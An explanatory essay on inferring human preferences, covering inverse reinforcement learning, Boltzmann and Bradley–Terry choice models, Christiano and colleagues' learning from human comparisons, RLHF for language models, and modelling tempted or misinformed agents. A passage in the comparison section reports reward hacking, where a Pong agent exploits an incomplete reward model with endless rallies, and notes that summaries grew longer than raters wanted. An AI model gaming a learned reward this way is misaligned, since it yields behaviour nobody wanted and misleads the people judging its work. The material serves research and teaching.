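# Inferring what people want from their comparisons and from mistaken or inconsistent choices

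## From what people choose to what they want

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists and cognitive scientists have studied it for decades, and a good deal of commercial software depends on it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of social networks, which pick stories, advertisements and possible contacts for a user based on the user's past behavior. Anyone who wants to build a machine that acts on human values faces the same task, because what people do and say is most of the evidence about those values.

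A person turns wants into choices through a process that is partly sensible and partly not. The learner (the person or program doing the inferring) sees only the choices. To infer the wants, the learner has to assume something about that process, and the answer depends heavily on the assumption.

### Reward, policy and planner

Suppose Ines gets to work either on foot or by bus. A *state* is her situation at a given moment, including where she is, what time it is, and whether it is raining. An *action* is something she can do in that state, such as set off on foot or wait at the stop. Her *reward function* gives each outcome or action a number for how much she wants it. For example, fresh air might get +1, getting soaked −2, and missing the morning meeting −20. Her *policy* is her rule for choosing an action in each state, such as walking when it is dry and taking the bus when it rains.

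The *planner* is the process that turns the reward function into the policy. An ideal planner would compare every route and pick the one with the highest expected total reward. Ines woke up ten minutes ago, so she probably won't do this.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a program finds a good policy by trial and error. The main obstacle to doing this for human wants is that nobody knows how to write down the reward function. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it isn't clear what function of camera pixels amounts to a well-scrambled egg. A robot trained on a simple substitute often scores well on it but leaves its owner dissatisfied.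 Driving poses a related problem. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) point out that a driver cares about several things at once, and that it is difficult to write down exactly how to trade them off. Asking the driver doesn't help much, because people act on preferences that they cannot report as quantities, as Evans and colleagues note in their conference slides on the 2016 paper.

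Another shortcut is to skip the reward function and copy the behaviour. This works for some tasks, but someone must be able to demonstrate them, and Christiano and colleagues observe that nobody can demonstrate how to move a robot with many joints and a body very different from a human's. Copying also reproduces the person's mistakes and ties the learner to the circumstances it observed. If Ines takes a job across the river, her old policy is useless, but her dislike of rain and of being late still affects what she should do. The slides describe the reward function as the "enduring cause" and the policy as a contingent effect.

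The case for learning rewards, however, depends on how accurate the inference is. A program that copies Ines will mostly do the kind of thing Ines does, but one that maximises a wrong guess at her reward function may very efficiently do things she would never do.

### Running the planner backwards

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the problem its standard form in AI, which is to extract a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. They thought a machine could use this to learn a skill from an expert, and a scientist could use it to find out what reward function a natural system, such as an animal, is maximising. Economists do something closely related, called structural estimation.

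Even on the generous assumption that the behaviour is optimal, many different reward functions make the same policy optimal, a problem Ng and Russell call degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward function that gives zero to everything makes every policy equally good, so it fits Ines's mornings perfectly, but we learn nothing about her from it. Ng and Russell choose the reward function under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from the alternatives. A computer can find this function efficiently, but the choice is only a way to break ties. Ines's actual wants may not be the ones that make her habits look as superior as possible.

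A different response is to stop insisting on a single answer and spread probability over many. This is *Bayesian inverse planning*, and the usual reference for it is Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. Their opening example is a woman who is walking down the street, suddenly stops, turns, and runs the other way. Perhaps she is erratic. Perhaps she changed her mind about where to go, or had just posted a letter and was hurrying to her next errand. An onlooker weighs such explanations without effort, and Baker and colleagues set out to describe the weighing with Bayes' rule:

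P(wants | actions) ∝ P(actions | wants) × P(wants)

The last term, the *prior*, is how probable the learner thought each set of wants was before seeing any actions. The middle term, the *likelihood*, is how probable the person's actions would be if they had those wants. To compute it, the learner uses the planner to predict actions from each candidate set of wants and checks how well they match what the person did. Multiplying the two terms and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one gives the *posterior*, which is what the learner should believe after watching. Ramachandran and Amir had applied the same rule to reward functions in 2007, combining prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over rewards.

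One of Baker and colleagues' experiments shows what the likelihood contributes. Sixteen participants watched animations of "aliens" moving through simple mazes with three marked goals, A, B and C. Each animation paused partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was. In one version, an alien walked around a solid wall, and participants thought A and B about equally likely. In another, the alien took the same path but the wall had a gap in it, and participants rated B well below A, because an alien bound for B would have gone straight through the gap. A learner can use the better paths that an alien passed up as evidence only if it has a model of how goals produce paths.

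In the mathematical model that best matched these ratings, the alien could change its goal partway through. This is decent evidence that people reason about one another in roughly this way, at least in mazes with three labelled destinations. It isn't evidence that the inferences are right about real people. The models also simplified the problem by assuming that the alien could see the whole maze, so they didn't cover cases where it was mistaken about the layout.

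### Choosing the better option most of the time

The likelihood needs a number for every choice, including the foolish ones. If the learner assumes that Ines always picks the best option, then one odd morning rules out the truth about her for good. Early work on inverse reinforcement learning did assume optimal behaviour. According to Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, the field soon moved on, and several groups with different motivations arrived at the same replacement, the *Boltzmann* (or softmax) choice model. The probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of β times its reward. With two options, a and b:

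P(a) = exp(β·r(a)) / [exp(β·r(a)) + exp(β·r(b))]

The rationality parameter β (Evans and colleagues write α) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. When β is zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit the probability of a mistake falls to zero. When a choice has later consequences, the learner uses the expected total reward that follows from it instead of the immediate reward.

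Researchers use this formula partly because it is convenient, but *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) also derives it by modeling a person who settles for options that are good enough. Suppose the learner knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best available reward by some average amount. The distribution that assumes nothing beyond that (the one with maximum entropy) is the Boltzmann distribution, and a larger average shortfall means a smaller β.

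Suppose that Ines walks on seven of ten dry mornings and takes the bus on the other three. The table shows what a learner should conclude for three values of β. For the last column, we assume the learner considers only two hypotheses, equally probable at the start, that walking is worth 1 more to her than the bus or 1 less.

| Assumed β | Chance that she walks, if walking is worth 1 more | Reward gap that best explains 7 walks in 10 | Posterior probability that she prefers walking |
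|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | none: every gap fits equally well | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.85 | 98% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.17 | over 99.9999% |

At β = 0 her choices are coin flips, so the learner learns nothing from seven walks in ten. At β = 1 the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, ln(7/3), or about 0.85. At β = 5 the same mornings imply a gap only a fifth as large, since someone that reliable would take the bus three times in ten only if she barely preferred walking. The data determine only the product of β and the gap, so many researchers leave β out, in effect setting it to 1, and let the scale of the rewards account for it. This is harmless unless the learner combines choices that people made with different degrees of care.

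The last column deserves some suspicion. Each walk multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers walking" by exp(β), and each bus ride divides them by the same factor. Four more walks than bus rides therefore give odds of about 55 to 1 at β = 1 and about 485 million to 1 at β = 5. Yet under β = 5 and a gap of 1, the chance of exactly seven walks in ten was about 3 in 100,000. The learner is almost certain of a hypothesis that predicted the data very badly, because the only alternative it considered predicted it even worse. Ghosal and colleagues prove more generally that a learner becomes more confident the higher the β it assumes, and that when the person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially in β.

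### Slips that average out and errors that don't

Boltzmann choice models one kind of mistake, the random slip. One morning Ines is distracted and boards the bus out of habit, and some other morning she makes the opposite slip. As long as β is above zero, she picks the better option more than half the time, so a learner that observes enough mornings will rank the two options correctly even if it assumes the wrong value of β.

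Evans and colleagues argue that most human errors have persistent causes and push choices in the same direction each time. If a bias repeatedly stops someone from choosing an option they prefer, a learner that models every error as noise will infer that they don't prefer it, and more data will increase its confidence in that wrong conclusion.

Their example is a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. Suppose the person smokes on 29 days out of 30. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 infers that smoking is worth about 3.4 more to this person than abstaining, and it predicts with 97% confidence that they will smoke tomorrow. The forecast is excellent, but the inferred preference may be backwards. This matters once a machine acts on it, because the machine would keep the house stocked with cigarettes when the person may want them kept out. The example doesn't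 rule out that the person really prefers smoking and that the regret is just talk. Predictive accuracy can't settle the question either, since both readings predict the same behavior.

A learner that has only β to work with must explain every surprising choice as noise. Baker and colleagues point out that a model in which the woman in the street has a single fixed goal can explain her sudden turn only as noise. The learner needs a model that includes errands to consider that she had posted a letter, and one that includes temptation to consider that the smoker is giving in.

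Evans and colleagues build in two such failings, ignorance and *time inconsistency*. Suppose Ines takes the bus on a fine morning because she believes the footpath is closed, when it reopened last week. Her wants and reasoning are sound, and she would walk if she knew the path was open. In a case of time inconsistency, she has all the facts and resolves every evening to get up early and walk, but her ranking of the two options reverses as the moment comes near, and every morning she would rather sleep in and catch the bus. The two cases look identical to an observer at the bus stop, but they call for different help. A notice about the footpath would solve the first problem, while a friend who rings the doorbell at seven might help with the second. People also fall short because good planning takes more computation than they can manage. *AI Researcher Owain Evans* (Kumar, 2016) reproduces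 the summary of a research grant to Evans, which gives the example of route planning, where people often do worse than Google Maps because they cannot compare as many paths.

### Choices on request and choices in life

How much a learner has to assume depends partly on where the choices come from. Jeon and colleagues treat almost any human behaviour as a choice from a set of options. The learner can see the options when someone says which of two clips of a robot is better, but it has to guess them when someone goes about their day, because the options are then everything else the person might have done. If it guesses wrongly, it may misread the choice. But each observation of everyday behaviour carries more information than a comparison, at least when the person is choosing well, because the person has chosen it over many alternatives instead of one.

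In 2017 Christiano and colleagues, then at OpenAI and DeepMind, published a method that infers what people want from comparisons they make on request. Bradley and Terry had supplied the statistics of paired comparisons in 1952, and by 2012 Akrour and colleagues and Wilson and colleagues had trained agents from preferences between stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with large neural networks and with raters who were not experts. Evans and colleagues instead use the choices people make in the course of life. They extended the inverse planning of Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum by giving the planner false beliefs and a weakness for temptation. Both methods keep the Boltzmann formula, but Christiano and colleagues use it to account for nearly every kind of error in human judgement, while Evans and colleagues model the errors caused by false beliefs and temptation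 separately and use the formula only for the errors that remain.

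## Learning a reward from human comparisons of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues show a person, called a *rater*, two short video clips of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and ask which is better. Raters only have to recognise good behaviour, so the method can teach things that nobody can demonstrate.

These agents need hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, so it is impractical for the rater to score all of it. Instead, the researchers use a modest number of the rater's answers to train a neural network, the *reward model*, to predict the reward that explains them. The reward model then scores everything else. In the Atari experiments, the agent practised for 50 million steps and the rater saw 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, about half a percent of the practice.

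### The loop

The method maintains two neural networks. The policy takes in what the agent observes and selects an action. The reward model takes in an observation and an action (in the Atari games, the last four frames of the screen) and outputs a number for that step. Three processes keep the two networks up to date:

1. The policy acts, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model predicts.
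2. The program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of this behaviour and sends them to a rater, who answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell".
3. Supervised learning adjusts the reward model so that it predicts the answers collected so far.

All three processes run at the same time, so the rewards change while the policy is still learning to earn them. Christiano and colleagues therefore chose policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly and had already worked with changing rewards in other research. Running the processes together also means that the rater always sees what the current policy does, including any odd behaviour it has learned since the last question.

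The questions become less frequent as training goes on. In the robotics tasks, a quarter of them are about an untrained policy that moves at random. After that the rate falls, reaching half its initial level after two million steps. The early answers give the policy a sensible goal, and the later ones cover situations that only a fairly competent policy reaches.

### From "left is better" to a number for every step

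The rater never gives a number and never comments on a single moment. To extract a reward for each step from answers like "left is better", the learner needs a choice model, and Christiano and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula. The two options are the clips, and the value of a clip is the sum of the rewards of its steps. Writing R₁ and R₂ for the two sums:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

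Boltzmann choice between two options is known as the *Bradley–Terry model*. The log-odds of choosing the first clip are R₁ − R₂, so only the difference in reward between the clips matters. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often one beats the other. The formula leaves out β, so the scale of the rewards is arbitrary. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding the same amount to every step of two equally long clips doesn't change the difference between them. The program therefore shifts and rescales the reward model's output before the policy trains on it.

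Suppose the rewards sum to 2 in the first clip and 1 in the second. The formula gives a probability of exp(2) / [exp(2) + exp(1)], or about 0.73, that the rater will prefer the first clip.

To fit the reward model, the program minimises the *cross-entropy loss*, which measures how badly the predictions match the answers:

loss = −Σ [μ₁ · ln P(clip 1 preferred) + μ₂ · ln P(clip 2 preferred)]

The sum runs over the stored comparisons. If the rater chose clip 1, μ₁ is 1 and μ₂ is 0. If they chose clip 2, these values are swapped. For a tie, both are one half, and the program discards comparisons marked "can't tell". In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the rater picks the first clip, 1.31 if they pick the second, and 0.81 if they call it a tie. Training lowers the total loss, so choosing the first clip widens the gap between the clips' reward sums, choosing the second pushes the gap towards reversing,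 and a tie shrinks it.

This is also how the network learns rewards for single steps from judgements about whole clips. Suppose that in one clip of Pong the agent misses the ball, and the rater prefers the other clip. Lowering the reward of any step in the losing clip would explain that answer equally well. But the same network scores every step of every clip, and over thousands of comparisons, misses keep appearing in the losing clips. Giving misses a low reward therefore explains far more answers than giving a low reward to the steps around one particular miss.

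The formula has an awkward feature. As the gap between two clips grows, the probability of a wrong answer falls to zero, but a rater who answers with the arrow keys can press the wrong one however obvious the answer is. So the researchers assume a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, and replace P with 0.9 · P + 0.05. In the example, this changes 0.73 to 0.71. The change matters much more when the reward model is confident:

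| Gap between summed rewards | P(better clip preferred), plain formula | The same, with 10% random answers | Loss from one wrong answer, plain formula | The same, with 10% random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.94 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.95 | 10.0 | 3.0 |

Under the plain formula, the loss from a wrong answer keeps growing with the gap, so a single mistake can outweigh many sensible answers. With the error term, the loss never exceeds −ln 0.05, or about 3. At a gap of 10, the error term also makes the wrong answer's influence on the reward model about 1,200 times weaker, so it has almost no effect on training. But a correct answer has just as little effect when the reward model strongly favours the wrong behaviour.

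### Which clips to ask about

A rater can answer only so many questions in an hour, and most pairs of clips would do little to improve the reward model. To find the useful pairs, Christiano and colleagues train an *ensemble* of three reward models. Each trains on as many answers as the database holds, drawn at random with replacement, so their training data differ somewhat. For each model, the program also holds back 1/e of the answers (about 37%) to check whether the model has merely memorised the rest. The program then puts the three models' rewards on a common scale and gives the policy their average.

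For every question it asks, the program draws ten candidate pairs and has each of the three models predict the rater's answer. It then sends the rater the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models give the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, the answer will show that at least one of them was badly wrong. The program skips a pair if all three give 50%, because the clips may simply be equally good.

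The researchers call choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation of the ideal, which would be to estimate how much each answer was likely to improve the reward model. On some tasks, it led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random.

### Eight robots, seven games and a backflip

To test the method, Christiano and colleagues took standard benchmark tasks, which come with a reward function, and hid the reward from the learner. They compared learning from human raters with learning from an *oracle*, a program that always prefers the clip with the higher true reward, and with ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. They blacked out the score display in the Atari games and removed the signals that end an episode when a robot falls over or a player dies, since the agent could infer from them that something had gone wrong. They also dropped a penalty on motor force,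 because raters can't see force in a video.

Most of the raters were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They took three to five seconds to compare an average pair, so each experiment required between half an hour and five hours of their work.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, such as making a one-legged hopper or a four-legged "ant" move to the right, training with 700 labels nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward, but was less stable. Human answers ranged from half as useful as oracle answers to equally useful, depending on the task. With 1,400 oracle labels, the method did slightly better than training on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward was easier to learn from because it also rewarded behaviour that usually comes before a high reward.

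The method did less well on seven Atari games, even with 5,500 human answers for each. Human feedback did about as well as the same number of oracle labels or slightly worse, and often only as well as 40% fewer oracle labels. On Space Invaders and Breakout, the agent never matched ordinary reinforcement learning, even with the oracle's labels. On Qbert, the agent trained by humans never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game can be confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's blog post on the same experiments, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) write more bluntly that the method failed to work at all on a couple of games, including Qbert and Breakout.

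On two tasks, agents trained on people's answers did better than the agents they were compared with. On the Ant task, human feedback clearly beat the oracle, apparently because the instructions told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The task's own reward function also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. In Enduro, a racing game, the agent has to overtake other cars. Random exploration rarely produces an overtaking move, so ordinary reinforcement learning had little to learn from. Raters tended to reward any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their answers outscored the one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm.

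Christiano and colleagues averaged the oracle and reinforcement learning results over three or five runs, but did only one run per task with human raters, so a difference between these results on any single task could be luck. On two of the robotics tasks, one of the researchers did the rating because time was short.

The method is meant for goals that have no reward function, and for these the researchers rated the behaviour themselves. They taught the hopper to do backflips with 900 answers in less than an hour, and a two-legged "cheetah" to run on one leg with 800. With about 1,300 answers they taught an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars, which it did much of the time but not when the background changed. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflipping robot went through about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours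 writing a backflip reward by hand, which produced a backflip that looked much less elegant. There was no score for checking these results, so they could be judged only from videos.

Answers were cheap, too. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 of them cost about $36, against roughly $25 of computing for an Atari run.

### What happens when a part is missing

The researchers then removed one component at a time, using oracle labels throughout. On the robotics tasks, comparing single frames instead of clips worked much worse, and matching the results from clips would have taken significantly more comparisons. Longer clips give the learner more information per comparison but less per frame. They also take longer to judge, although raters need a moment to work out what is happening in even the shortest clip. To keep raters from spending most of their time on this, Christiano and colleagues chose the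 shortest length beyond which judging time grew in proportion to clip length.

Another test replaced comparisons with scores. The oracle reported the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. Although a score carries more information than a choice between two clips, scores worked much worse on the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that the numbers were hard to fit. On Atari, where the program reduces every reward to roughly its sign, neither format was consistently better. The main reason for asking people to compare clips was that the researchers found people give consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. This experiment couldn't test that, because an oracle is consistent in either format.

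Collecting all the answers at the start of training sometimes produced a Pong agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score. It returned the ball the same way each time, in rallies that went on indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, so the agent gained nothing by ending a rally. This gap presumably arose because an untrained agent constantly misses the ball and rarely wins a point, so the early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about winning.

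Leike and colleagues describe the volleys as *reward hacking*, meaning that the policy earns a high predicted reward with behaviour that nobody wanted. Once the answers stop, the reward model gets no feedback on new situations, and some of its predictions for them are too high. The policy then moves towards those situations. If answers keep coming, a rater eventually compares an endless volley with a clip in which the agent scores, and prefers the clip with the score. The failure came from a lack of answers about the behaviour that the policy went on to learn. Better raters would not have prevented it, because the labels in this experiment came from an oracle that made no mistakes.

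### The rater that the formula assumes

The formula is a very simple theory of people. It assumes that the rater has one reward function, adds up the reward over each clip, and picks the clip with the higher total. Apart from the occasional random keypress, the chance of an error depends only on how close the totals are.

Several contractors often labelled the same run, so the single reward function may be a blend of several people's. Christiano and colleagues list inconsistency between contractors as one possible reason why human labels did worse than the oracle's in Atari games. The formula cannot represent two raters who want different things, so their disagreement counts as evidence that the clips are about equally good.

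Adding up the rewards implies that the order of events doesn't matter. Two clips with the same steps in a different order get the same total, though many people would prefer a clip where a robot stumbles and then recovers to one where it recovers and then stumbles. This probably makes little difference in a clip of a second and a half. A sum can still express some preferences that seem to depend on the whole clip. In the Reacher task, where a robot arm tries to touch a target, the instructions told raters that staying at a middling distance was better than being near for a while and then far. A penalty proportional to distance gives the same score to a clip with distances of 0 and 2 as to one with distances of 1 and 1. A penalty on the square of the distance gives them −4 and −2, so the clip with the steady distance ranks higher, as the instructions required.

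Much of the goal came from the researchers. For the hopper, raters had to judge movement to the right first and use height only to break ties. For Atari, they had to play the game for five minutes beforehand and then ignore how the agent had got into its situation. So the human experiments mostly show that a reward model can recover a goal that someone has already explained to the raters. The oracle experiments favour the method even more, because an oracle compares behaviour by adding up a single reward function and makes no mistakes.

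The assumption about errors matters most for learning values, because the formula treats any persistent bias as a preference, as with the reluctant smoker. Asking for comparisons may reduce the problem of temptation, since the person judges from outside the situation. The smoker might well choose the day without cigarettes if asked on a calm afternoon which of two days went better. But if the calm answer is the mistaken one, the reward model cannot detect the error.

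Benchmark scores also don't show whether the inferred reward is right. In Enduro, the raters gave credit for nearly overtaking other cars, which the game does not. This made their answers an inaccurate estimate of the game's reward function, but it also made the agent play better.

### From video clips to text

Researchers soon applied the same approach to language models, under the name *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They fitted a reward model with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but the model gave each whole summary a single number, so they didn't need to assume that rewards add up across moments.

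They also stopped collecting answers live and sent raters large batches instead, which left more time to train the raters and check their work. Given what happened in Pong, that sounds risky. Part of their protection was a penalty for drifting away from the model they had started from:

total reward = reward model's score − c · ln[new probability of the summary / original probability]

The constant c sets the strength of the penalty. If training makes a summary 100 times more probable, the penalty is about 4.6c. The penalty discourages the policy from producing text unlike any the reward model was trained on, because the reward model's scores are least reliable for such text.

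Raters preferred summaries by a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time (parameters are a model's adjustable numbers). The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only learned to imitate human summaries. The models trained on comparisons had also learned to write longer summaries, and when Stiennon and colleagues corrected for length, the preference for these models' summaries over the human-written ones fell by about five percentage points.

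Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended this from summaries to almost anything a user might ask. Their InstructGPT models started from OpenAI's GPT-3. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking is a quick way to collect comparisons, since one ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then used it to train the language model by reinforcement learning. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

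The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and their disagreements could reflect mistakes or different preferences. If there is one best answer and each rater picks it 84% of the time, two raters agree in about 73% of cases (0.84² + 0.16²). They would agree just as often if 84% of raters firmly wanted one kind of answer and 16% firmly wanted another. A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the pooled comparisons infers the same reward gap, about 1.7, in both cases, so when raters want different things, the policy learns to please the 84%. Ouyang and colleagues claim only to have captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, and not broader "human values".

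### Human comparisons in training today

RLHF in this form was only briefly the standard recipe for *post-training*, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes how the recipe changed. In 2024, openly documented recipes added *verifiable rewards*, which come from a program that checks the answer to a mathematics problem or runs the model's code. In 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek made these rewards central to training its R1 model. Several developers now train specialist models and merge their skills into one model.

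Verifiable rewards have made human comparisons less central, but they can't replace them everywhere. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) points out that these rewards are reliable but require an answer that a program can check. No program can check whether a letter of condolence strikes the right tone. For tasks like that, *JudgmentBench* (2026) names two dominant forms of supervision, preferences and *rubrics*. Developers can use preferences to train a reward model or to adjust the policy directly, as in direct preference optimisation (DPO). A rubric splits quality into explicit criteria, and another language model judges the answer on each. That makes the reward easier to inspect, but also very dependent on the judge, according to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026). Someone or something also has to write the criteria, which brings back part of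 the problem that comparisons were meant to avoid.

Language models now make much of the comparison too. In *reinforcement learning from AI feedback*, a language model supplies the preferences, sometimes guided by written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this as an answer to the difficulty of collecting enough human labels. Part of that difficulty is cost. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives about $500,000 as the price of a smaller contract for preference data, compared with $36 for the Atari experiments. Comparisons also become less useful as the model changes. Lambert writes that they work best when they concern the output of the model being trained or a closely related one, which is much the same lesson as in Pong.

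Where people still do the comparing, their judgements may be used to train a second model that imitates them, and the policy then learns from that model. NVIDIA's report on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes an RLHF stage with a *generative reward model*, a language model that reads two answers, scores the helpfulness of each and ranks them. NVIDIA trained it partly on human preferences, including votes from a public website where visitors compare chatbots. The report cites evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley–Terry reward models and are harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a generative reward model compares every pair of answers that the policy produces for a prompt.

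Developers of the most capable commercial models publish less detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that paid workers help improve its models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It also says that post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a written constitution. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning, and adds that chats may enter the training data when users press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Human comparisons are therefore still in use, but Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

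## Inferring preferences from agents with false beliefs and inconsistent choices

Evans and colleagues model false beliefs and temptation separately. A model with only false beliefs could represent a smoker who wants to quit as believing, while he smokes, that smoking is worth it. Evans and Stuhlmüller object to this approach in *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online textbook they wrote with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan. They argue that a belief should change in response to an observation, but a craving changes what the smoker wants without telling him anything new about the world.

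### Choosing a route

The agents in the model are simulated diners who walk through a small grid of streets. The grid has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Each diner picks a direction at every step, and the walk ends when they enter a restaurant.

Evans and colleagues begin with a diner who knows the whole map and is never tempted. This diner follows the Boltzmann formula:

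P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · V(s, a))

Here s is the diner's current state, a is an action, and V(s, a) is the total reward the diner expects after taking that action:

V(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′, a′)]

The first term is the action's immediate reward, which the paper calls a utility. The second is the average value of what follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the diner takes there. V appears on both sides, so a computer has to expand the formula step by step until the walk ends.

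The value of an action therefore depends on what the diner expects to do later. This first diner predicts those later choices accurately, including the occasional slip, because a′ comes from the same Boltzmann formula as the real choices.

### Rewards that shrink with delay

Evans and colleagues represent temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies a reward d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). The constant k sets how steeply rewards lose value with delay, and at k = 0 delay makes no difference.

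Their example is a choice between $100 and $110 a day later. Suppose k is 1 per day. If the $100 is available now, the $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55, so the person takes the $100. If the two payments are 30 and 31 days away, they are worth 100/31 = $3.23 and 110/32 = $3.44, so the person prefers the $110. But on the thirtieth day the $100 is available immediately, and the person switches to it. This happens because the discount curve is steep near the present and almost flat further out. For these two sums, any k above 0.1 produces the reversal.

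*Exponential discounting* never has this effect because it multiplies a reward by the same fraction for every day of delay. A payment tomorrow therefore compares with one today exactly as a payment in 31 days compares with one in 30. According to the slides by Evans and colleagues, any other form of discounting makes a person's preferences inconsistent over time.

It is less clear whether real people discount along a hyperbola. The lecture notes *Behavioural Economics* report that people typically want $20 in a month in place of $15 today, which implies an interest rate of about 345% per year. They want $100 to wait ten years, which implies only 19% per year. The rate falls with delay, as it should under hyperbolic discounting, but a single hyperbola doesn't fit both answers. The one-month answer implies a k of 0.33 per month, and the ten-year answer implies a k of about 0.05.

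According to the notes, choices about money are also a poor measure of patience. Someone who can borrow and lend freely should take whichever payment is worth more at market interest rates, then borrow or save to spend the money when they like. Wiegand (2026), in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time*, measured the same people's discounting repeatedly and found systematic variation within individuals, whereas Evans and colleagues give each agent one fixed value of k.

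### Alice gives in and Beth takes a detour

What someone does depends on both how they discount and whether they foresee the reversal. An agent who foresees it is called *sophisticated*, and one who doesn't is called *naive*. In *Sophisticated present bias*, Collins gives the example of sophisticated people who know that if there is a jar of cookies in the house, they will eat them.

Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference between naive and sophisticated agents with two diners who have similar preferences. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the vegetarian café by the shortest route, but it passes the donut shop D2, and she ends up eating a donut there. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer route that avoids D2 and reaches the café.

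To make a donut tempting, the model gives each restaurant two rewards, one on arrival and one a step later. The paper doesn't give numbers for this example, so the ones below are only an illustration. Let k be 1. A donut brings +10 on arrival and −10 a step later, for a total of 0. The café brings −10 and then +20, for a total of +10. At the start of the walk, D2 is three steps away and the café is five. The discounted values are:

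- donut at D2: 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50
- café: −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19

Alice therefore sets out for the café. As she walks, both places get closer, but the donut gains value much faster:

| Steps left to D2 | Value of a donut there | Value of the café | Alice prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the start) | 0.50 | 1.19 | café |
| 2 | 0.83 | 1.33 | café |
| 1 | 1.67 | 1.50 | donut |
| 0 (the door) | 5.00 | 1.67 | donut |

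At the door, with β = 1, she goes in about 97% of the time.

To put this into the formulas, Evans and colleagues keep track of the delay d between the moment of planning and the moment of acting:

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(β · V(s, a, d))

V(s, a, d) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + E[V(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The two types of agent differ only in how they predict the next action, a′. The naive agent draws it from P(a′ | s′, d + 1), which still measures delays from the present. When a naive Alice imagines standing at the door of D2, she compares a donut three steps away with a café five steps away, so she expects to walk past. The sophisticated agent draws it from P(a′ | s′, 0). Both agents act with d = 0, so only the sophisticated agent predicts its own choices correctly.

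Beth knows that the short route would end with a donut at D2, which is worth 0.50 to her from the start. A detour that reaches the café in seven steps is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97. If D1 is two steps away in another direction, a donut there is worth 0.83, so the detour is her best option. If the detour were closed, she would go straight to D1. Sophistication can therefore lead her to eat a donut sooner, and an onlooker who saw her walk into D1 might reasonably conclude that she had never wanted the café.

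Economists look for similar behaviour outside grids. *Temptation and Self Control* (Dean, 2022) sets out the theoretical prediction that people who are tempted, sophisticated and certain about the future should want to commit themselves in advance. People who are unsure about the future have a reason to keep their options open, so failing to commit is only weak evidence that someone is naive.

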